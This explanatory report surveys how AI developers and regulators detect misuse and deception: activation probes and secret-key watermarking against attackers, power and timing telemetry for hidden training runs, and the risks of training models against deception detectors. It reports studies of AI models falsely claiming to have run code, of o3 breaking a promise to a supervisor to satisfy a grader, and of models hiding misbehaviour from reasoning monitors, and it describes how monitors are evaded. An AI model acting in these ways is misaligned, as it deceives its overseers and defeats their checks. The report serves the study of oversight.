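Other companies use a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber-related requests. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic accepts that this will stop some harmless work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

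### Checks on a model's own deception

There is less public evidence that companies use activations to monitor a model's own deception while it is in use. OpenAI describes its production monitors for unauthorised model behaviour as classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, which suggests that they take text as input.

Anthropic examines activations for signs of deception before release. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it looked for warning signs in transcripts from the model's training. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card, an automated system identified features in the activations that corresponded to ideas such as deception and cheating on tasks. It flagged transcripts in which the strength of one of these features was at or above the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them.

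Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, using a natural language autoencoder, a neural network that turns an activation into a written description. In one coding conversation, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another conversation, the model gave sensible support to a distressed user, while the descriptions referred to a graded test that nobody had mentioned.

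A written description is easier to understand than a probe's score, but it comes from another neural network and may be wrong. In the coding example, the conversation already shows that the claim was false, and the activations add evidence that the model was not simply confused. Anthropic mostly used the method on conversations that its other monitoring had flagged. The system card presents the findings as examples of behaviour, not as a measurement of how often the method catches a lie or raises a false alarm.

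### Activation watermarking

An ordinary probe looks for a direction the model already has, so anyone with a copy of an open model can train a similar probe and practise getting past it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) makes the direction secret instead. Like the Gemini probes, its monitor looks for misuse by users.

The company uses a secret key to draw a random direction for each layer it wants to monitor. It then trains the model a little further, so that its activations turn towards these directions when it writes something harmful and away from them when it doesn't. The training also penalises changes in what the model writes. To check a response, the company measures the cosine of the angle between each activation and its layer's secret direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.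 It averages these values, giving later tokens more weight because harmful content tends to become more explicit as a response continues, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The secret directions are hard to guess because activations have so many dimensions. In 3,600 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/60. An attacker can build the same monitor with another key, but its directions will be almost unrelated to the real ones. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than switching randomly between malware detectors does.

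Aremu and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and set every monitor to a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed under one type of automated attack. In the first column, the attacker ignored the monitor. In the second, the attacker practised on a substitute, which for the watermark was a version with a different key.

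| Monitor | Undetected, attacker ignores monitor | Undetected, attacker practises on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, reads text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

Practising on a probe they trained themselves made the ordinary probe much easier for attackers to evade, because the two probes find nearly the same direction. With the watermark, an average of 37% of harmful responses went undetected, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Practising on four keys at once didn't help either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks got past all four keys, and six of those also got past a fifth key.

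The 37% makes the watermark look stronger than it is, because an attacker who ignored the watermark did better, at 68%, than one who practised against it. If attackers use whichever approach works better, the watermark's 68% is still an improvement on the other monitors' 88% to 93%, but a much smaller one. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from different sets of prompts. On three other types of attack that ignored the monitor, the watermark missed between 34% and 67% of harmful responses, and the ordinary probe did better than the watermark on one of them.

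The extra training also made the model slightly worse at some tasks. Its scores on seven standard tests changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming. But the training lets the company give each rule a separate direction and find out which rule a response broke. In one test, the model had memorised a secret about each of 20 invented people. The monitor was right 80% of the time about whose secret a response had revealed, compared with 5% for guessing.

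The key is harder to replace than a cipher key because the company has to retrain the model. If the key leaks, an attacker can test attacks on the real monitor and use only the ones it fails to detect. Aremu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker never learns whether the monitor has raised an alarm, so the company could not immediately block a response or suspend an account without revealing some of that information.

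Using a watermark against a model's own deception would be harder still. The company would need labelled examples of the model lying to train the watermark, just as Jayabahu's mixed probes needed them. The secret direction would also be part of the model the company was monitoring, so it would be secret from users but not necessarily from the model.

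## Power, memory and timing as signs of hidden AI training

The power draw, memory use and timing of AI chips are unintended signals that can show whether the chips are training a model or only running one. In most of this research, the adversary is a company hiding a training run from a regulator, or a customer hiding one from its cloud provider. Only a few small studies treat the model itself as the adversary, and they test whether it takes longer to lie than to tell the truth.

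### Rules that apply only to training

Some proposed AI rules would restrict training but not the use of existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. An inspector checking a limit on development may only need to establish how much of a data centre's computing went into development and how much into other work, and then examine the development work. A cloud provider could help by classifying the work on its chips.

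From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A government that wanted to check such reports would need a way to detect unreported training.

### What training does to a chip

A language model processes a token by multiplying activations by its parameters, layer after layer. This is the forward pass, and ordinary use of a model, called **inference**, requires only the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The backward pass needs about two multiplications for every one in the forward pass: one to compute how the layer's parameters affected the error, and one to pass the error back to the previous layer.

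The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so learning from a token takes about three times as much as just processing it. A model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion operations per token for the forward pass and 40 billion for the backward pass. Methods that adjust only a few of the parameters need less. After a batch of tokens, the optimizer updates the parameters.

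Training takes three times as much computation per token as running a model, but it does not triple a chip's power draw. A fully loaded chip performs a similar number of operations per second either way and processes fewer tokens in training, so an inspector who can't count the tokens can't use the factor of three directly. Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether the ratio of computation to memory traffic could identify training. On one type of chip, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training (35.3%) fell within the range for training. The researchers had picked these set-ups as difficult cases, so this is not a false-positive rate for everyday work, but it rules out a test based on that ratio alone.

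The pattern over time is more informative. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and each phase loads the processor and memory differently. A developer can disguise the cycle but can't leave out the backward pass or the update, because the model would learn nothing without them.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari built a detector that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the chip and its memory are, the amount of memory in use, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Malware detectors read their processor counters thousands of times a second, so this signal is far coarser. It also protects privacy, because none of the readings contains the model, its training data or a customer's text.

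They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to those used in large data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they disguised. Another 352 were inference, such as running a chatbot or transcribing speech, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and described each with 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how fast the memory filled and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

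Its accuracy was 98.2%, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as the result before any disguises, but they calculated them from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include nearly all the disguised ones.

The test kept all the windows from one run together, but many programs had several runs, so the same program could appear in both the training and test data. Leaving out one undisguised program at a time was a harder test, and accuracy still averaged 97.6%. When trained on eight of the nine chip models, the detector was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work from the remaining one. But a detector trained on a single consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware.

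### Five rounds of disguise and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari then ran repeated rounds in which they invented new ways for an evader to disguise training, tested them on the existing detector, and retrained it on the results. They tried 20 families of strategies. In the fifth round, the evader also knew the internal workings of the detector from round four. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector identified, from the worst result to the best.

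| Round | Previous round's detector | After retraining on the same strategies | On strategies left out of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows the detector | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

For round 1, the previous detector is one that had trained only on undisguised work.

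The retrained detector caught every disguise strategy it had been retrained on, but only because the researchers knew which recordings were of AI training. A regulator would have no labelled examples of a disguise that had worked. Banks have a similar problem with new types of fraud, but they eventually find out when customers report missing money.

The last column is closer to a real test because, for each family of strategies, Rahman and Tajdari trained the detector on all the others and tested it on the one left out. Detection averaged 95.2% for evaders without inside knowledge. This may still overstate how well the detector would catch a truly new strategy, because it had often trained on related strategies from the same round. The first column shows how a detector performed on a new set of strategies when it had seen none of them. The worst result improved in each of the first four rounds,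 then fell back to 6% once the evader knew how the detector worked.

The detector therefore depended partly on secrecy, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Rahman and Tajdari compare round five to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Evaders may not need to steal it, since attackers learned enough about malware detectors by training copies of them. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to attack it, which is a good way to find its weaknesses but also lets evaders practise on it.

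Retraining eventually stopped working in the malware experiments. It kept working here, but there were only five rounds, and all the disguises used a standard programming toolkit. A developer who rewrote the chip's low-level code might hide training better.

Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% even for strategies left out of retraining. This is relevant to the proposed rules, which concern runs on thousands of chips, although the largest test used eight. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to the distinctive traffic between chips that train together. None of the nine readings measures the fast link that carries most of this traffic, so the detector must have picked up the traffic's effects on other readings, such as power draw.

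### What hiding costs

Most ways of hiding training slow it down. A run confined to a fifth of each chip's capacity takes five times as long. A developer who needed three months on 10,000 chips would need 15 months, or 50,000 chips to finish on time. Even if the developer has legitimate work for the other four-fifths, the new model still arrives a year late.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes evasion unviable for the largest training runs, but they did not measure how much evasion slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested four disguises on a single chip and found that they reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model. The disguise that most often escaped detection reduced it by 34% to 69%, so a run would take 1.5 to 3.3 times as long.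 A company in a close race might find that too slow, while a government with spare chips might accept it.

### False alarms in a large data centre

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are secretly training a model. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, one reading of every chip would flag about 989 of the 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 99,000, or about 3,029. About a quarter of the flags would be right. In the experiment, 97.4% of flags were right because more than half of the windows came from training.

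Repeated readings can help greatly if their errors are independent. The next table shows what would happen if the regulator acted only after a chip was flagged several times in a row.

| Flags required in a row | Training chips flagged | Innocent chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 2 | 978 | 93 | 91% |
| 3 | 967 | 3 | 99.7% |

But the errors are probably not independent. If an unusual simulation looks like training in one half-minute, it will probably look like training in the next. In the extreme case, the detector would wrongly flag the same 3,029 chips every time, and the share of correct flags would stay at a quarter.

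Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors persist even with longer windows. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and no higher than 99.0% with windows of up to two minutes. A two-minute window contains 24 times as much data, which should have removed nearly all the errors if they were random. Rahman and Tajdari give no error rates for whole runs, so it is unclear how much a day or a week of monitoring would help. Readings from different jobs on the same chip should be more useful than further readings from one job.

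The regulator may need fewer investigations than there are flags, because a large job occupies many chips and one investigation can cover them all.

### When the operator controls the readings

All these results assume that nobody can falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud customer, who controls only their own programs, as long as the provider is honest. But an operator who owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could invent them or replay old ones from permitted work.

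Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system needs three protections. The operator must be unable to alter the readings at the source, the chip must sign them so that nobody can replace or replay them on the way to the inspector, and the monitoring program must prove that it is genuine. Baker and colleagues expect security features built into chips to give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers. They recommend combining several independent methods, including sensors outside the chip.

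A simple external check is to measure power at the wall, which Rahman and Tajdari did for 49 programs on a desktop computer, using an ordinary smart plug. For undisguised work, each extra watt that the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the plug, so the chip's readings were accurate. Under some disguises, the rest of the computer worked harder and drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for undisguised AI and scientific programs. The chip's own readings do not include this power, so hiding one signal created another, as also happens when someone copies a camera's fingerprint.

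Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip instead of using the chip's own readings. The probe recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. The recordings covered 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip briefly draws less current because memory speed limits this step. A much cheaper sensor might be enough, since accuracy was still 94.6% with about 38,000 measurements a second.

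Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 disguised training runs that used four strategies. They trained a detector on three strategies at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the four strategies, but only an estimated 48% to 88% for the other. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip during an update raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule specifically for that strategy, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle an unexpected disguise. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

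Real data centres may be harder to monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second recording of training contained a complete update, but a very large training run may update less often. Their inference recordings covered only models reading text in bulk, whereas a chatbot also writes its answer one token at a time. Someone would also have to install the probes and protect them from tampering. Baker and colleagues list forged physical signatures among the problems that still need research.

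### Timed challenges for untrusted machines

An inspector who trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it can set the chip a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four such tasks in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Three are calculations that take longer when the chip is busy with something else. One consists of many guesses that the chip can make in parallel, another consists of steps it must perform in order, and the third multiplies large matrices, the main operation in AI models.

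The fourth task checks whether the chip's memory is free. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of it with random data, which the operator can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends a new random number, and the chip has to combine it with the stored data in an order that depends on the number. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the data has to travel back over a slower connection. On an Nvidia H100 chip, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to distinguish the two cases easily.

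The method can be public because each challenge contains a new random number, as with the vibration patterns that check for a fake face on a video call. The memory test occupies most of the chip's memory, which a legitimate customer then can't use, and the other three tests consume power and slow down the customer's work. Monfared and colleagues can tell one model of chip from another by small rounding differences, but they can't distinguish two chips of the same model, so a correct answer does not prove which chip produced it.

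Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested it only on chips that were running language models, not training them. A slow answer shows that the chip or its memory is in use, but not what for. Monfared and colleagues also set no formal thresholds and report no false-positive or detection rates, so it is too early to compare their method with the other two.

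### Does lying take a model longer?

Timing might also reveal deception by a model, but the evidence is thin. People usually respond more slowly when they lie, partly because they have to suppress the truth. A reasoning model's response time depends largely on how many tokens it writes before it answers. Outsiders can sometimes count these tokens even when they can't read them. For example, OpenAI's developer interface hides the reasoning but reports its length.

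Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in three open models. They gave each model 210 multiple-choice questions in each of three roles, telling it to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without regard for the truth. All three models used fewer reasoning tokens when they told the truth.

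| Model | Truth compared with lies | Truth compared with answers given without regard for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer tokens | 9.4% fewer tokens |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer tokens | 51.8% fewer tokens |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer tokens | 75.3% fewer tokens |

The figures for Gemma exclude answers with no reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning for 28.4% of truthful answers but only 5.8% of lies, so the full difference is larger than the table shows. The correlation between response time and token count was 0.97 and above 0.99 for the two models that ran on the researchers' own computers, and 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they used over the internet.

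The last column is a reason for doubt. Morales and colleagues had expected answers given without regard for truth to need the least reasoning, because the model would not have to work out what was true, but these answers needed about as much reasoning as lies, or more. The models may have spent the extra tokens working out what an unusual instruction required, and a model that lied for its own reasons would have no such instruction to interpret. In some of its reasoning, Qwen debated what the role meant and whether the instruction was a safety test.

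These are also averages over the same questions in each role, but a detector has to judge one answer at a time. Suppose the length of reasoning typically varies by a factor of two from one answer to the next, for reasons unrelated to honesty. The differences in the first column would give an AUC of about 0.54 for Gemma, 0.77 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Qwen. The factor of two is invented for this example, and Morales and colleagues did not test a detector.

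A little evidence comes from models that nobody told to lie. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had models choose between two options in a game and then send the other player a message. Four reasoning models wrote longer reasoning before messages that misstated their choice. Taylor and Bergen had not planned this analysis, and they did not test whether length could identify individual false messages. The longer reasoning may also have come first and led the models to notice that a false message would help them win.

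Another experiment instead links longer reasoning to honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. Models chose the honest option more often when they had to reason first, and generally more often still when they had to reason for longer. The researchers set the length of the reasoning, whereas Morales and colleagues let the models decide, so both results can be true. But if longer reasoning also makes an honest answer more likely, length is a poor sign of deception unless the inspector knows why the model reasoned for so long.

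## Whether to train AI models on the signals used to check them

Developers who can detect deception in a language model could train the model against the detector, by rewarding it when the detector finds nothing. That might make the model honest, or it might remove the signal without removing the deception. Researchers disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. A more cautious option is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to reject finished models.

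### Written reasoning as a signal

The content of a model's reasoning can be a much better sign of deception than its length, which is a poor one. The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is called a **chain of thought**. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models about to misbehave often write their intention openly in this text, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can read the text and flag it for review.

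Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers without grading the reasoning. The reasoning, like the model's activations, may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. The reasoning remains an unintended signal as long as nothing in training rewards the model for making it look innocent.

On hard tasks, a model may have to write down some of its reasoning. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform only about 60 steps in sequence before it has to write something. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow a sequence of up to 60,000 steps. Models often write out their reasoning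 on easier tasks too, but only out of habit, which further training could change.

Korbak and colleagues warn that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and that models may write down only the innocent part of it. New designs that let a model reason at length in its activations would remove the need to write any reasoning down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track such changes by having a language model rate legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

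### Three routes to a clean signal

Unlike a forger, a model can come to produce clean signals without learning about the detector or deciding to get past it.

The most direct way to train a model on these signals is to reward it when they show nothing wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program called a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader takes off points whenever a detector raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by answering honestly or by telling a lie that the detector misses. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewarding success while penalising detected violations can favour undetected ones.

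Training can affect a model's reasoning even if nobody is asked to grade it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. People who rate the answers may see the reasoning too, and prefer models whose reasoning sounds pleasant.

Developers can also produce clean signals by discarding the versions of a model that a detector flags and building on the rest, without any version having to change its behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a similar process mathematically. In its model, copies of an AI agent follow the same inherited policy, and people keep the copies whose actions they reward. If every copy takes an unrewarded action, the policy dies out.

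Fixing training tasks in response to a monitor's findings can have the same effect as training on the monitor's signal. Suppose developers fix each task where the monitor finds a model reasoning about cheating. Tasks where models cheat without writing about it will stay in use. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could put "evolutionary pressure" on the reasoning over several training runs.

Finally, a model can learn about detectors from text, because its training data may include research papers and news stories about how developers check models. Of the three routes, only this one resembles a forger reading a scientific report, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone. It may only have learned which behaviour usually goes with a description of being monitored. Korbak and colleagues list how such knowledge affects a model's written reasoning as an open question. There is now some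 evidence that documents about graders, at least, can change what a model does.

### What reinforcement learning spreads

That evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

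They trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then did a coding exercise in which it had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: documents say grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: documents say grader rewards honesty | Gap |
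|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment counts against the explanation that the late version had absorbed all documents more thoroughly. Its documents described preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

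Højmark and colleagues call this behaviour **reward-seeking**, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It can look exactly like good behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but holds back because it expects a grader to notice. Such a model would do well on a test of honesty, but its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects no check. Training it to behave better may only teach it more about what graders reward.

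Written reasoning exposed much, but not all, of the reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least some cases they acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to show which part of o3's training mattered. Højmark and colleagues did find that training history matters when they compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the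 original and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

A rare trait can become common this way. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts involve working out what the grader rewards, and these score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the odds of the trait rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. About half of the attempts have it after 25 rounds, and about 99% do after 50. Real training is less regular, but the trait still spreads only because attempts that have it score better, without any plan by the model.

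Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) aims to replace such illustrations with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because it scores well across many kinds of task. If a trick helps on one task in 100, a model practises it in only 1% of training, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards on every task. If a detector's verdict counts toward the score on every task, learning to satisfy the detector also raises the score on every task.

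### The case against training on the signal

OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for flagged reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour from its reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. This leaves the developer worse off, because the monitor no longer detects the problem. The number of alarms also falls, just as it would if the training had worked.

That July, Korbak and colleagues warned more broadly that directly training a model's reasoning could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. The risk applies even to harmless-looking goals, such as making the reasoning shorter or removing offensive language. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who wrote as individuals.

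"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning becomes less useful to the monitor during training, a developer might return to an earlier version. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but embarrassing passages would also pressure the company to train the reasoning to look safe.

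OpenAI's stated policy has moved in the same direction. In 2026, the company said that it uses monitors that read written reasoning to flag risky actions while training and evaluating its Astra model, and that it will report how monitorable its future models are. A developer can monitor a training run in this way without rewarding the model for passing the monitor.

Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. More research would be needed to know when that is true.

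The objection is also weaker if training rewards the model for being informative instead of for showing no signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning leaves out what a reader needs to predict the model's behaviour, it includes this information in a form nobody can follow, or it states the information clearly and the monitor still gets it wrong. Training explicitly for monitorability improved it in several settings, including in models where it had deteriorated. It remains unclear whether the gains survive further training.

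### The case for a robust detector

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, makes the case for training on these signals in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). It worries most about models that deceive their developers during testing and cause harm after release. A reliable lie detector would let developers trust their tests, find out which training methods fail, and try again. If the detector also stayed accurate when models were trained against it, developers could use it to make models honest as well as to catch dishonest ones. FAR.AI says research "is not there yet".

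An invented scoring scheme shows how robust the detector would have to be. Suppose a lie earns 10 points, an honest answer earns 6, and an alarm deducts 20. The detector wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, which reduces their average score to 5. If it catches 90% of lies, the average lie scores −8, and training should favour honesty. But if it catches one kind of lie only 10% of the time, those lies score 8 on average, more than honest answers, so training will make them more common. To prevent this, the detector would have to catch more than 25% of every kind of lie the model might try, however high its average catch rate.

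A larger penalty lowers the share of each kind of lie that the detector needs to catch. At 100 points per alarm, that share is only a little over 9%. But no penalty can help with a kind of lie that the detector flags less often than it flags honest answers, because a larger penalty would then penalize honesty more than lying. The detector's error rates also have to hold steady as the model changes. Probes can't yet be relied on for this, since they can do well on one kind of deception and poorly on another.

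FAR.AI gives two reasons to expect a model's internal signals to stay reliable longer than its text under ordinary reinforcement learning. First, the model needs its internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult. Second, ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. FAR.AI reports that models in its recent experiments showed surprisingly little tendency to adapt to probes.

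The second reason weakens once a developer rewards clean probe readings, because the reward puts pressure on the activations. The amount of pressure depends on the method. A developer can use the probe only to score finished attempts, which affects the activations indirectly, or can adjust the model's parameters specifically to change the probe's reading. FAR.AI accepts that activations can change readily under direct optimisation, so its argument does not support adjusting the parameters this way.

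FAR.AI's earlier paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), found that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive. A closer look at one example suggested that the detector responded strongly to whether a statement was true and worked well on data outside its training set, but relied partly on spurious correlations. Training could therefore reward a model for changing those incidental features while it continued to lie. FAR.AI now wants tests on much larger and more varied datasets, and more information from AI companies about how they detect and reduce deception in training.

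### Rejecting finished models

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by training several models without the detector, testing each finished model with it, and discarding those that fail. Suppose the detector catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20 of 100 candidates are bad, on average two bad models and 76 good ones pass, so about 2.6% of those that pass are bad. If 90 are bad, on average nine bad models and 9.5 good ones pass, so about 49% of those that pass are bad.

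The calculation works because the detector did not influence the models, so its error rates still apply. If the developer had trained the models against the detector, and the training had only removed the signal, every model would pass and the test would provide no information.

| Bad models among candidates | Bad among those that pass, detector kept out of training | Bad among those that pass, training removed only the signal |
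|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% | 90% |

The last column is the worst case, since training against a detector may also make some models honest. Selection with a good test can't make up for a training method that nearly always fails, as the 49% shows. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 49% to about 9%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Researchers could test for shared weaknesses by training a model against one detector and checking whether the other still worked.

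Developers learn from failures and build on the models that passed, rather than picking finished models at random and starting afresh each time. This brings back the pressure that comes from discarding flagged versions. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are bad, and the detector passes 760 good models and 20 bad ones. If the next generation inherits both the behaviour and the clean readings of these survivors, the detector will miss all the bad models in it. The share of bad models after testing will still be 2.6%, but a developer who assumes that the detector still catches 90% of bad models will calculate about 0.3%.

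Learning from failures is nevertheless one of the main reasons to build a detector. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that developers could study ways to prevent misalignment by iterating, or even training, against detectors, and that this becomes more useful as detectors become more robust. After each change, however, the developer has to work out whether the model improved or the detector stopped working. A detector that played no part in the earlier decisions can help, but it becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose what to try next.

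Candidates from one company may also share their faults. Suppose the company's method is equally likely to produce only good models or only bad ones. If the first model passes, it has about a 10% chance of being bad. If two models fail and the third passes, the third has about a 97% chance of being bad, because two false alarms in a row would be very unlikely if the method produced good models. An outside auditor would therefore need to know how many versions failed before the released one passed.

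## How fast adversaries adapted, and why the speeds differ

Fake videos began to pass the blink detector within weeks. For most of the other signals, nobody knows how long real adversaries took to adapt, or whether they adapted at all. The table compares the seven cases, with two rows for fake videos because the blink and pulse signals failed in different ways. "Field" marks evidence about real adversaries, and "lab" marks experiments in which researchers acted as the adversary.

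| Signal | What the adversary could learn | Feedback | Adaptation time | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking in fake videos | The flaw and the fix, from public articles | Immediate, by watching the fake | Field: a few weeks, from one witness | Lab: distortions around a pasted face, for a time |
| Pulse in fake videos | The published method | Immediate, with a pulse-reading program | None to measure: face swaps kept the pulse unintentionally | Lab: maps of blood flow (preliminary) |
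| Sensor noise in photographs | Everything except the owner's private pictures | Immediate, with a copy of the matching program | Lab: one or two years. Field: unknown | Lab: testing many of the owner's pictures together, in part |
| Processor counters | Enough to train a copy of the detector | Lab: a verdict on every query. Field: unknown | Lab: four years, then one round after each retraining. Field: unknown | Lab: switching detectors at random |
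| Digits in accounts | The whole test | Immediate, with a spreadsheet | Unknown | Comparison with other people's records (untested) |
| Typing, device and spending patterns | Little beyond whether a payment went through | Field: seconds | Imitation: unknown. Field: fraud shifted to other methods over several years | Field: strong authentication, against the fraud it was designed for |
| A language model's activations | Lab: enough to build a similar probe | Lab: only from the attacker's own substitute | Lab: one stage of practice. Field: unknown | Lab: a secret direction, in part |
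| Power and memory use of AI chips | Lab: little at first, the full design in round five | Lab: results after each round | Lab: some disguises passed in every round. Field: unknown | Lab: retraining on labelled disguises |

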